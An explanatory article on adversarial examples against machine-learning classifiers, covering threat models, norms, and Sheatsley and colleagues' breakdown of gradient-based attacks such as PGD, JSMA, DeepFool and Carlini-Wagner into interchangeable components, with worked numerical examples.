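# The Space of Adversarial Strategies: How Attacks on Classifiers Vary Across Threat Models

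## Attacks on classifiers and the threat models behind them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It might label an email as spam or legitimate, a file as malware or harmless, or a photograph by the kind of object it shows. Most classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and they may be right nearly every time on new inputs of the same kind. But an attacker can often make one fail by altering the input slightly, sometimes so slightly that a person wouldn't see the difference. The altered input is called an **adversarial example**. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a modified testing sample that makes a model misclassify or misbehave once it is in use. Adversarial examples are used against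 models that have already been trained, whereas tampering with the training data is a different attack called poisoning.

Spam filters were among the early targets. Vassilev and colleagues credit two 2004 papers, one by Dalvi and colleagues and one by Lowd and Meek, with showing that adversarial examples exist for linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature of a message and compare the total with a threshold. Deep neural networks followed in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues fooled image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used a similar idea to get malicious PDF files past learned detectors. Both groups used the gradient, which measures how the model's output responds to a small change in each part of the input, to decide how to alter the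 input. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks, says the malware work came first, while Vassilev and colleagues treat the discoveries as independent. The two groups also set themselves different problems, and differences of that kind have caused difficulties in the field ever since.

### The smallest change that works

To a classifier an input is a list of numbers, its features: the brightness of each pixel, say, or the count of each word. Write x for the list, y for its correct label, f for the classifier and ε for the attacker's changes. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, give the usual statement of the attacker's problem, which amounts to this:

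minimise ‖ε‖ₚ, subject to f(x + ε) ≠ y and ‖ε‖ₚ ≤ φ

The attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the label wrong, and gives up if that change is larger than φ. The number φ is the attacker's **budget**. The attacker, or the researcher playing the attacker, chooses it.

The double bars stand for a **norm**, a measure of the size of a change, and published attacks have mostly used three. The ℓ0 norm is the number of features changed. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature. These can disagree wildly about the same alteration. Take an image of 784 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in the much-used MNIST dataset, with brightness running from 0 to 1:

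| Change to the image | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel shifted by 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Every pixel shifted by 0.03 | 784 | 0.84 | 0.03 |

The single bright dot and the faint overall haze are almost the same size in ℓ2. An ℓ0 budget of ten pixels allows the dot but not the haze, which changes far more than ten pixels. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows the haze but rules out the dot, because the dot changes a pixel by more than 0.1. A success rate therefore means very little unless the reader knows which norm limited the attack.

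Researchers first used norms to measure changes to images, treating a small norm as a proxy for a change that a person would not notice. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether norms mean much for other kinds of data, or even for images, but use them because they have become standard in attacks.

The formula also doesn't show that attacks can have different goals. Some look for the smallest change that flips the label. Others treat φ as a fixed budget and use it to push the model's **loss** as high as they can. The loss is large when the model's output is far from the correct label. Since training lowers the loss to raise accuracy, raising the loss is a natural way to lower accuracy, and Sheatsley and colleagues add that it helps adversarial examples carry over from one model to another. An attack that stops once the label flips has a different goal from one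 that uses the whole budget to drive the input deep into the wrong class, so a score designed for one goal will tend to underrate an attack built for the other.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

A **threat model** describes what the attacker wants, what they know, what they may change and what resources they may use. Biggio, Fumera and Roli defined it in roughly the form researchers still use in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014). They assume a rational attacker with a goal, some knowledge of the classifier and some capability to manipulate data, and they ask what such an attacker would do.

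A spammer's goal is to get as many messages as possible past the filter. Her knowledge may include any of five things that Biggio, Fumera and Roli list: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters (here, the weight on each word), and any feedback the filter returns when she tries a message on it. Her capability is that she writes her own messages, so she can misspell the words that give her away. She cannot edit other people's legitimate mail, and customers must still be able to read her messages. Malware authors face a stricter form of this last constraint, since the altered file must still run.

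For images, Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack by Sharif and colleagues on face recognition, in which the attacker prints and wears a pair of patterned eyeglass frames. The attacker's capability is limited to the part of the picture that the frames cover, but the colours there can change a great deal. The change is visible, and of the three norms, ℓ0 comes closest to describing it. The attacker's goal may be either to go unrecognised or to be recognised as a particular other person.

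An **untargeted** attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, so that f(x + ε) ≠ y, where y is the correct label. A **targeted** attack succeeds only if the model gives a wrong label t that the attacker chose, so that f(x + ε) = t. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the targeted goal is at least as hard. With only two classes, the goals are the same because there is only one wrong label, such as "harmless" for malware. Sheatsley and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks because choosing a target requires a reason from the application and some classes are harder to reach than others. They expected attacks to rank about the same in the targeted setting but did not test this.

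The literature usually describes an attacker's knowledge in terms of access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such information, and must either query the model and observe its outputs or build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they transfer. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, as when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box attacks broadly, so that the attacker also knows the training data and any defence the model's owner has added. An attack designed around that defence is called an adaptive attack.

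Few real attackers have white-box access. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation. White-box attacks are still worth studying because defenders want to know the worst an attacker could do. Sheatsley and colleagues argue that an attacker with full access can find adversarial examples with the tightest norm constraints. A model that withstands such an attacker should also withstand a less-informed one with the same goal and budget, provided the white-box attack was as strong as full access allows. A weak white-box attack can make a model seem more robust than it is.

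### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is **adversarial training**, in which the developer attacks the model during training, attaches the correct labels to the resulting adversarial examples, trains the model on them, and then attacks the updated model again. Vassilev and colleagues credit Goodfellow and colleagues with introducing the method and Madry and colleagues with developing it. They count it among the few kinds of defence that have held up, alongside methods that offer some form of proof. The stronger the attack during training, the more resistant the model becomes. However, generating the attacks takes computing time, and the finished model usually does worse on unaltered inputs.

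Sheatsley and colleagues use "robust" in a specific and fairly narrow sense when they compare robust with non-robust models. They trained their robust models by replacing each batch of training inputs with adversarial examples produced by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the input within budget. For MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they took their settings from Madry and colleagues. For the other datasets, they chose the settings that gave the best accuracy over clean and attacked inputs together. Each robust model was therefore trained against one attack with a particular norm and budget, and its resistance to attacks that are built differently or use a different norm has to be measured.

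### How earlier taxonomies sorted attacks

Researchers classified attackers by their circumstances long before anyone compared attack algorithms in bulk. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) used three axes and illustrated them with an intrusion detector, which labels network traffic as normal or hostile. The first axis, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter the detector's training, from exploratory attacks, which look for weaknesses in the detector without altering its training. The second, security violation, separates attacks on integrity, which get hostile traffic labeled as normal, from attacks on availability, which cause so many false alarms and missed intrusions that the detector becomes useless and its administrators may switch it off. The third, specificity, ranges from attackers who need one particular intrusion to get through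 to attackers who will settle for any. Under this scheme, an adversarial example that gets an intrusion past a trained detector is an exploratory attack on integrity.

The word "targeted" has two meanings in this literature. Barreno and colleagues (2006) use it for attacks aimed at particular inputs, and call the opposite "indiscriminate". In later work on adversarial examples, a targeted attack is one aimed at a particular wrong label. A spammer who must get one specific message into the inbox is carrying out a targeted attack in the 2006 sense. The newer distinction doesn't apply here because, with only two labels, each message has only one possible wrong label.

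The 2006 scheme has no axis for the attacker's knowledge, but Barreno and colleagues do discuss it. They assume, as is standard in security, that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. Such an attacker may need only a few well-chosen probes to work out the detector's state, while one who does not know what type of boundary the detector draws between normal and hostile inputs might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the whole input space. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (not the NIST report of the same title), Huang, Joseph and colleagues later discussed how the application itself limits what an attacker can do.

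Biggio, Fumera and Roli turned the earlier classification of attacks into a procedure for testing classifiers. Ordinary evaluation assumes that the inputs a classifier meets in use will follow the same distribution as the data its designer collected, an assumption that an attacker deliberately breaks. They argue that the designer should therefore simulate plausible attacks before deployment, rather than wait for real ones and patch against them. Each simulation starts from an explicit statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The possible goals include the integrity and availability violations of the older scheme, as well as privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the classifier.

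The March 2025 edition of the NIST report has the broadest scope. Vassilev and colleagues divide predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, such as chatbots, and note that most industrial applications are still predictive. For each type, they sort attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The capabilities they list for attacks on predictive systems are control over training data, the model, test inputs and source code, as well as query access and limits on control of the labels. Evasion, their term for making an adversarial example, requires control over test inputs, and its black-box form relies on queries.

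These schemes describe the attackers a defender should worry about, but not which algorithm each attacker should run. Biggio, Fumera and Roli come closest, since they hold that goal, knowledge and capability together determine an optimal attack strategy, which specifies what share of the samples to alter and how to alter the features of each. The attacker still has to find that optimum. For a deep network the attacker's problem is not convex, so a search can get stuck at a solution that is only better than those near it. Practical attacks on such networks are therefore approximations, and different approximations fail in different cases. Vassilev and colleagues describe several notable white-box attacks on images and the norms each uses, but do not rank them.

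### Results that could not be compared

A reader of the original papers could not easily have worked out the ranking either, as the two discoveries of 2013 show. Szegedy and colleagues, as Vassilev and colleagues summarise them, looked for the smallest change to an image, in ℓ2 norm, that would produce a chosen wrong label. Biggio and colleagues instead lowered a PDF malware detector's score for "malicious" to get files that it would pass with the greatest confidence. If the image attack needed smaller changes and the malware attack produced more confident errors, the two results would be compatible, and the papers would still not show which method is stronger.

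Later attacks differed even more in their assumptions. In the versions that Sheatsley and colleagues studied, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Approach works in ℓ0, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack in ℓ2, and PGD in ℓ∞. An author could correctly show that a new attack beat its predecessors under the norm, budget and measure of success it was designed for, but that result could be little evidence of how the attack performed in any other setting. Sheatsley and colleagues complained of "disparate assumptions in threat models and incomparable definitions of optimality". Three years later, Vassilev and colleagues also called results in the field "routinely incomparable" and blamed the lack of reliable benchmarks.

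Sheatsley and colleagues split the well-known attacks into components that choose a direction of change (the surface) and components that move the input (the traveler), which goes further than rerunning the attacks side by side under a single set of rules. Most of these components turned out to be interchangeable, so a part from an ℓ2 attack could be used in an ℓ∞ one. The well-known attacks are therefore only a few of the many that can be built from these components.

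## How an attack chooses a direction: losses, saliency maps and norms

In the scheme of Sheatsley and colleagues, the **surface** of an attack takes the current input and returns one number per feature. The number's sign shows whether to increase or decrease that feature, and its size shows how much to change it relative to the others. The **traveler**, which includes the optimiser and any random start, then moves the input a short way in the direction given by these numbers, and the cycle repeats from there.

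The surface has four layers: the model's Jacobian, the gradient of a loss, a saliency map and a norm. A small linear model is enough to follow all of them. It has three features and three classes, and it computes a score (a logit) for each class:

f₁(x) = 3x₁ + x₂

f₂(x) = 2x₂ + x₃

f₃(x) = x₁ + 2x₃ − 0.2

The model picks the class with the highest score. At x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) the scores are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.3, so it picks class 1, which is correct. The attack succeeds if the model picks either of the other two classes.

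### The Jacobian

The **Jacobian**, J, is a table with a row for each class and a column for each feature. Each entry is a derivative, ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score of class j rises as feature i rises. For a linear model the entries are simply the weights:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (correct) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Class 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Class 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

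In a neural network the entries change from one input to the next, so the attack must recompute them after every step. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, built the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Approach (JSMA) around this table. They illustrate its use with a tiny network trained on the logical AND of two inputs. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raises the output from 0.11 to 0.95, because the derivative peaks sharply there. The derivative is small where either input is close to 0, so an attacker would do better to search other regions.

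Most attacks never write the table down. They compute the gradient of a loss L with respect to the input, but by the chain rule that gradient is

∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂f) · J

The first factor gives the rate at which the loss changes with each class's score. Multiplying it by the Jacobian J sums the rows of J, weighted by these rates. Every loss gradient therefore uses the Jacobian, and losses differ only in the weights they give its rows.

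Computing a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows takes much less work than computing the rows separately. Standard software gets the sum from a single backward pass through the network, whereas separate rows generally take one pass per class. Sheatsley and colleagues put the computation for the full Jacobian on the order of d · c, for d features and c classes. The Jacobian has 96 entries for a phishing detector with 48 features and two classes, and 30,720 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 features and ten classes. JSMA and DeepFool both need the separate rows, and Sheatsley and colleagues criticize the literature for largely overlooking the computation this requires.

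*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives some idea of the difference. On a 2015 laptop, with one of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool took 1,100 milliseconds per image, while the fast gradient sign method, which uses the sign of a single loss gradient, took 180. The gap doesn't isolate the time spent on the Jacobian, since DeepFool also takes more than one step. An attacker can reduce the computation by computing fewer rows of the Jacobian. The version of DeepFool in the CleverHans library of attacks, documented in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), has a setting for the number of classes to test against, but the nearest wrong class may be one that the attacker left out.

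### Four losses

Cross-entropy, which most classifiers minimise in training, is the usual loss for an attacker to raise. The model first turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The loss is then

−Σᵢ ŷᵢ log yᵢ

where yᵢ is the probability of class i and ŷᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Only one term survives, minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. The resulting weights on the Jacobian's rows are the probabilities themselves, with 1 subtracted from that of the correct class. In the example they are −0.52, 0.29 and 0.24, and the gradient is (−1.34, 0.05, 0.76). The attacker should lower feature 1, raise feature 3 and hardly touch feature 2, which helps class 2 but helps the correct class as well.

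Cross-entropy can fail when a model is very confident. Suppose the developer multiplies every weight and bias in the example by 100. Every input keeps its predicted label, but the scores at x become 200, 150 and 130. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of class 1 now rounds to exactly 1, so its row gets a weight of 0 in the gradient. Only the tiny weights on the other two rows remain, and the computed gradient is positive for all three features. An attacker who follows its signs and raises every feature equally will increase the correct class's lead.

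Carlini-Wagner loss avoids the softmax and uses the lead directly. Writing y for the correct class and δ for the change made so far, the attacker lowers

‖δ‖ₚᵖ + λ · max( f_y(x) − max{fᵢ(x) : i ≠ y}, 0 )

The right-hand term is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, and it drops to zero once that class's score catches up. From then on, the attack can lower the loss only by reducing the left-hand term, the size of the change. This makes the loss suitable for finding small changes, whereas cross-entropy keeps rising as the input moves deeper into the wrong class.

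The constant λ sets the relative weight of the two terms, and a bad value can make the attack fail. In the example, with p = 2, any λ below 1/11 makes the attack stop before it reaches the boundary, because the last part of the path adds more to the left-hand term than it takes off the right. The original attack searches for a good value as it runs. Sheatsley and colleagues judged that search too slow for a study that also measures computing time, and fixed λ at 1.0 throughout. They therefore tested a faster variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and its results shouldn't automatically count against the original.

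The difference of logits ratio (DLR) starts from the same lead but divides it by the gap between the highest score and the third highest:

−( f_y(x) − max{fᵢ(x) : i ≠ y} ) / ( f_π₁(x) − f_π₃(x) )

Here π₁ and π₃ are the classes ranked first and third. The attacker raises this value, which in the example is −0.5/0.7, or −0.71. Multiplying every score by 100 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same and the rounding failure does not arise. However, the attacker can bring the ratio closer to zero by widening the gap in the denominator as well as by shrinking the lead in the numerator. At the starting point, this effect is strong enough to turn the gradient towards raising feature 2 and lowering feature 3, but it fades as the lead shrinks.

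DLR needs at least three classes because its denominator uses the third-largest score. For datasets with fewer, Sheatsley and colleagues say they use the second-largest score instead. If that is the only change, the numerator and denominator are equal for every correctly classified input, so the loss is always −1 and its gradient is zero, which gives the attack no direction. Poor DLR results on a two-class problem could therefore be due mainly to this substitution rather than to the standard loss.

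Identity loss returns only the correct class's score, f_y(x). Sheatsley and colleagues added it as a placeholder so that attacks such as JSMA and DeepFool, which have no loss of their own, would fit the scheme. With this loss alone, the attacker tries to lower the correct class's score regardless of how the other classes' scores change.

The table shows how far the input in the example can move in each loss's initial direction before its label changes. The third column gives this distance in ℓ2. The fourth gives how far each feature must move if the attack keeps only the signs of that direction and changes all features by the same amount.

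| Loss | Direction in which to move x | Distance to the boundary (ℓ2) | Change per feature, signs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (−1.34, +0.05, +0.76) | 0.160 | 0.100 |
| Carlini-Wagner | (−3, +1, +1) | 0.151 | 0.100 |
| Difference of logits ratio | (−2.24, +2.45, −0.61) | 0.197 | 0.167 |
| Identity | (−3, −1, 0) | 0.198 | 0.233 |

Cross-entropy takes a slightly longer route than Carlini-Wagner because it gives weight to class 3, which the input never reaches. Identity loss does badly because lowering feature 2 lowers the score of class 2 more than that of the correct class. These distances assume that the attack never recomputes its direction. With DLR, recomputing it after every tiny step reduces the distance in the last column from 0.167 to 0.117. Identity loss gains nothing from recomputing here because its gradient is the same everywhere in a linear model.

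### Three saliency maps

A **saliency map** is a rule that turns the Jacobian into a score for how useful it is to change each feature. The one in JSMA serves targeted attacks, with t as the target class. Papernot and colleagues reason that a feature is worth raising if doing so increases the output for t and decreases the outputs for the other classes taken together. Let a be the derivative of the target's output with respect to the feature, and b the sum of the other classes' derivatives. The feature's score is

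0 if a < 0 or b > 0; otherwise a · |b|

Another map, used to find features to decrease, reverses both inequalities and scores each remaining feature as |a| · b. The attack changes the highest-scoring feature by a set amount, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats until the model outputs the target label or the attack reaches its limit on changed features.

Very few pixels pass both tests, so Papernot and colleagues scored pixels in pairs. In their example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each fails alone, but the pair passes because the sums are a = 4.5 and b = −5.9. Larger groups would pass more often but would require checking many more combinations. On a network for MNIST digits, the attack produced the chosen wrong digit 97.10 per cent of the time and changed 4.02 per cent of the features on average.

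Sheatsley and colleagues changed this map in two ways to make it fit with the other components. They dropped the target class and they dropped the choice between raising and lowering. In their Jacobian saliency map, a is the derivative of the *correct* class's score and b is the sum of the derivatives for all the wrong classes. The score is

0 if a and b have the same sign; otherwise |a| · b

A positive score means the attacker should raise the feature and a negative score means the attacker should lower it, so one map replaces two. They describe the result as functionally different from the original, though built on the same idea. They also scored features individually and gave a score of zero to any feature already at the limit of its range. They report that this implementation was at least as effective as the original JSMA, and often more so.

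The new map can still be zero for every feature. In the example, the correct class's derivatives are (3, 1, 0) and the wrong classes' derivatives add up to (1, 2, 3). Features 1 and 2 score zero because the signs agree, and feature 3 scores zero because a is zero. The map therefore gives no direction, even though a modest reduction in feature 1 would change the label. This happens because the map depends on how each score changes on its own, while the label depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same quantity to all three scores never changes the label, but it can change a and b. Softmax probabilities cancel out that quantity, and applying the same formula to them gives (−0.40, 0.001, 0.13), a sensible direction. A three-feature model can't show how often this happens in trained networks, but the example makes a zero in the Jacobian map weak evidence that a feature is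 useless.

DeepFool works from geometry. The boundary between the correct class y and a rival k is the set of inputs where their scores tie. In a linear model it is flat, and its straight-line distance from x is

|f_k(x) − f_y(x)| / ‖J_k − J_y‖₂

where J_k is the row of the Jacobian for class k. For class 2 in the example the scores differ by 0.5 and the rows by (−3, 1, 1), which gives a distance of 0.5/√11, or 0.151. For class 3 it is 0.7/3, or 0.233. The nearest boundary is therefore the one with class 2, and the shortest way there is straight across:

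(0.5/11) · (−3, 1, 1) = (−0.136, +0.045, +0.045)

Because a neural network's boundaries are curved, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the network with the linear model that matches it at the current input, step to that model's nearest boundary, and repeat until the label changes. In their tests this took fewer than three rounds. The attack often ends exactly on the boundary, so they enlarge the final change by 2 per cent to push the input across. The method is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change, though they believe it comes close.

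They also give a version for other norms. Set q = p/(p − 1) and write v for J_k − J_y. The step becomes

( |f_k(x) − f_y(x)| / ‖v‖_q^q ) · |v|^(q−1) · sgn(v)

with k now the class for which |f_k(x) − f_y(x)| / ‖v‖_q is smallest. For ℓ2, q is 2 and the step is the one above. For ℓ∞, q is 1 and the middle factor disappears, leaving an equal change of 0.5/5 = 0.1 on every feature, with signs (−, +, +). The derivation covers p from 1 upwards, so it does not extend to ℓ0.

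Sheatsley and colleagues recast this step as a saliency map. They call their formula identical to the original, but the printed version differs in two ways. It reverses the order of subtraction between the rows, which is harmless if the attack subtracts the result. It also omits the absolute value around v, so when q is 2 the signs cancel and every feature moves in the same direction. The omission is presumably a slip in the notation, but the 2015 formula is the safer starting point for rebuilding the attack.

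The paper's ordering of components changes DeepFool more substantially. The original DeepFool step is long enough to reach the estimated boundary at once. In the paper's scheme, the norm layer rescales the saliency map's output, keeping only its direction, and the traveler then sets how far to move.

The remaining option, the identity saliency map, leaves the loss gradient unchanged. Cross-entropy attacks such as PGD use it. It is also the easiest map to combine with the various losses. The other two maps compare the Jacobian's rows class by class, but in a loss gradient those rows are already added together, and the printed formulas don't specify exactly how to combine, for example, cross-entropy with the DeepFool map.

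### The norm layer

The last layer fits the direction to the attacker's budget. Writing ∇ for the list of numbers that comes out of the saliency map, Sheatsley and colleagues use these rules:

- for ℓ∞, sgn(∇), which keeps the signs and discards the sizes;
- for ℓ2, ∇/‖∇‖₂, which keeps the proportions and scales the whole to length 1;
- for ℓ0, the sign of the single largest entry, with zero everywhere else.

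Each rule follows from what its norm measures. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any feature, so once one feature has moved by 0.1, the rest can move by 0.1 without increasing the norm, and it makes sense to move them all. The ℓ2 norm grows with the sum of the squared changes, so changing each feature in proportion to its gradient has the most effect for a given norm. The ℓ0 norm counts the features changed, however far each one moves, so it makes sense to pick the most influential feature and push it.

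In the example, the rules turn the direction (−3, 1, 1) into three different perturbations that reach the boundary with class 2. Each one leaves classes 1 and 2 tied, and moving any further changes the label.

| Norm layer | Change to x | ℓ0 cost | ℓ2 cost | ℓ∞ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single largest feature (ℓ0) | (−0.167, 0, 0) | **1** | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Unit length (ℓ2) | (−0.136, +0.045, +0.045) | 3 | **0.151** | 0.136 |
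| Sign (ℓ∞) | (−0.100, +0.100, +0.100) | 3 | 0.173 | **0.100** |

All three changes come from the same model, input and gradient, but each is the smallest only under its own norm. The attacker can reach the boundary only with the sign rule if the ℓ∞ budget is 0.12, and only with the unit-length rule if the ℓ2 budget is 0.16.

The ℓ0 column doesn't show how far a feature moves. Raising feature 3 alone by 0.35 brings class 3 level with class 1, and this change also has an ℓ0 norm of 1, though the feature moves more than twice as far. Choosing the largest entry keeps the movement short, which matters in practice because features have limits, and a pixel that is already nearly white can't get much brighter.

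The choice of norm also affects DeepFool's published results. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with the fast gradient sign method, whose steps suit ℓ∞, on four networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Measured in ℓ2 relative to the size of the image, the sign method's changes were between about 3.5 and 5 times as large as DeepFool's. When they used the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool and measured in ℓ∞, the ratio fell on every network, to between about 1.9 and 3. DeepFool's changes were still smaller, but part of its original advantage came from measuring a sign-based attack in ℓ2. The narrower gap still overstates DeepFool's advantage somewhat, because DeepFool fitted the size of the change to each image, while the sign method used one size for a whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of it.

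The table lists the surfaces of the well-known attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random start. The last three attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard package that runs several attacks on the same model: two automatically tuned versions of PGD (APGD), and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), a descendant of DeepFool.

| Attack | Loss | Saliency map | Norm layer |
|---|---|---|---|
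| JSMA | Identity | Jacobian | ℓ0 |
| DeepFool | Identity | DeepFool | ℓ2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Carlini-Wagner | Identity | ℓ2 |
| BIM | Cross-entropy | Identity | ℓ∞ |
| PGD | Cross-entropy | Identity | ℓ∞ |
| APGD-CE | Cross-entropy | Identity | ℓ∞ |
| APGD-DLR | Difference of logits ratio | Identity | ℓ∞ |
| FAB | Identity | DeepFool | ℓ2 |

BIM, PGD and APGD-CE have the same surface, as do DeepFool and FAB, so within each group the attacks differ only in how they move the input. Four losses, three maps and three norm layers make 36 possible surfaces, and these eight attacks use five of them. Sheatsley and colleagues paired all 36 with every traveler they could assemble, which gave 576 attacks.

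## How an attack moves the input: random starts, variable changes and optimisers

Once the surface has produced a direction, the traveler moves the input. Sheatsley and colleagues assign the parts of published attacks that alter the gradient to the surface, and those that alter the input itself to the traveler. An attack may start from a random point, and it may replace the features with new variables that keep the input within the valid range. It must also have an optimiser, which turns each direction into a step.

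### The random start

BIM starts at the original input, whereas PGD first shifts every feature by a random amount:

x ← x + U(−φ, φ)

Here φ is the budget and U(−φ, φ) is a number drawn uniformly at random between −φ and φ, separately for each feature. A search on a deep network can get stuck at a local optimum, so starting from a different place gives the attack a chance of finding a better one.

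Sheatsley and colleagues call the random start Random-Restart, although PGD uses it only once, before the first step. An evaluator who wants actual restarts has to run the whole attack several times and keep the best result for each input.

### The change of variables

A pixel's brightness has to stay between 0 and 1. Most attacks enforce this by clipping: if a step takes a pixel to 1.07, they set it back to 1. Clipping can upset an optimiser that carries information from one step to the next, because the optimiser may go on pushing a pixel that can no longer move. The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids clipping by searching over a new variable w for each feature, defined by

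x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

where δ is the change made so far. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1, whatever value w takes.

The change of variable makes features near their limits hard to move. For a pixel of brightness v, the brightness changes at a rate of 2v(1 − v) as w changes, which is 0.5 at mid-grey and falls to zero at black and white. Lowering w by 0.1 darkens a mid-grey pixel by 0.050 but a pixel at 0.99 by only 0.002. A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so an implementation must move it slightly inside the range before the attack begins. This is common because most pixels in an MNIST digit are completely black.

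### The four optimisers

Write gᵢ for the direction that the surface gives at step i, and α for the step size. The simplest optimiser is stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + α · gᵢ

Stochastic gradient descent is called "stochastic" because, in training, the gradient depends on a random sample of the data. An attack on a single input involves no such sampling, so in practice the optimiser takes a plain step in the chosen direction. Sheatsley and colleagues cite earlier work in which BIM, with α at 0.01, needed only three such steps to reduce leading models to about 2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

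Adam, which the Carlini-Wagner attack uses, gives each feature its own step size. It keeps running averages of each feature's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A feature with small but consistent gradients therefore moves about as fast as one with large gradients.

Momentum Best Start comes from the two APGD attacks in AutoAttack. It adds part of the previous movement to each new step:

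xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + η · α · gᵢ + (1 − η) · (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)

With η at its usual value of 0.75, the first step has length 0.75α. If the direction stays the same, the steps soon grow to almost α. If the direction then reverses, the next step is only 0.5α long, because the movement carried over from the previous step cancels part of it. This damps the zigzagging that occurs when an attack keeps overshooting. The attack also adapts its step size automatically, which gives it its name. When progress stalls, it shortens its steps and resumes from the best point so far.

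Backward SGD comes from FAB and tries to stay close to the original input, x_org. Sheatsley and colleagues print the update as

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (1 − η) · α · gᵢ + η · (x_org + α · g_org)

where g_org is the direction for the original input, and η now sets the strength of the pull towards it. If xᵢ is already misclassified, a backward step follows:

xᵢ₊₁ ← β · xᵢ₊₁ + (1 − β) · x_org

If β is 0.9, the backward step shrinks the total change by a tenth. An attack can therefore cross the boundary, move back towards the original input and cross again at a nearer point.

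The first of these formulas can't be right as printed. It adds a fraction of x_org to the whole of xᵢ, so any positive η would brighten an image even if both directions were zero. Presumably xᵢ should also be multiplied by (1 − η), which would make the result a weighted average of two points. The error doesn't affect the experiments, because Sheatsley and colleagues set η to zero.

### Eight known attacks and 568 others

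With both halves in place, each known attack becomes one row of choices:

| Attack | Loss | Saliency map | Norm layer | Random start | Change of variables | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Cross-entropy | Identity | ℓ∞ | No | No | SGD |
| PGD | Cross-entropy | Identity | ℓ∞ | Yes | No | SGD |
| JSMA | Identity | Jacobian | ℓ0 | No | No | SGD |
| DeepFool | Identity | DeepFool | ℓ2 | No | No | SGD |
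| Carlini-Wagner | Carlini-Wagner | Identity | ℓ2 | No | Yes | Adam |
| APGD-CE | Cross-entropy | Identity | ℓ∞ | Yes | No | Momentum Best Start |
| APGD-DLR | Difference of logits ratio | Identity | ℓ∞ | Yes | No | Momentum Best Start |
| FAB | Identity | DeepFool | ℓ2 | No | No | Backward SGD |

When attacks are broken into components, half a decade of attack papers amounts to a few changes to two or three designs. BIM and PGD differ only in the random start. Replacing PGD's optimiser gives APGD-CE, and replacing the loss of APGD-CE gives APGD-DLR. A single substitution also turns DeepFool into FAB.

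Two settings for the random start, two for the change of variables and four optimisers combine to make 16 travelers. Pairing these with the 36 surfaces gives 576 attacks, or 192 for each norm. Eight of them are in the table, and Sheatsley and colleagues describe the other 568 as previously unexplored.

That description somewhat overstates how new the 568 attacks are. One is DeepFool's surface with an ℓ∞ layer, and the original DeepFool paper already had an ℓ∞ version. Another is FAB with an ℓ∞ layer, and FAB also has a published ℓ∞ form, as Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. The reassembled versions aren't identical to the published ones, but the ideas were not new. A large number of attacks also doesn't guarantee much variety. Pintor and colleagues complain that most existing attacks are small variations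 on one technique and tend to fail together, as when a single defence defeated several projected-gradient attacks in much the same way. Recombining the parts of such attacks could well reproduce the shared weakness many times.

### How interchangeable the parts are

Sheatsley and colleagues claim that the components are "broadly mutually compatible", so that an attacker can add, omit or swap them. Every combination does run, given a few patches such as the substitute for the difference of logits ratio on two-class data. But a component can run in a new attack without doing the job it was designed for.

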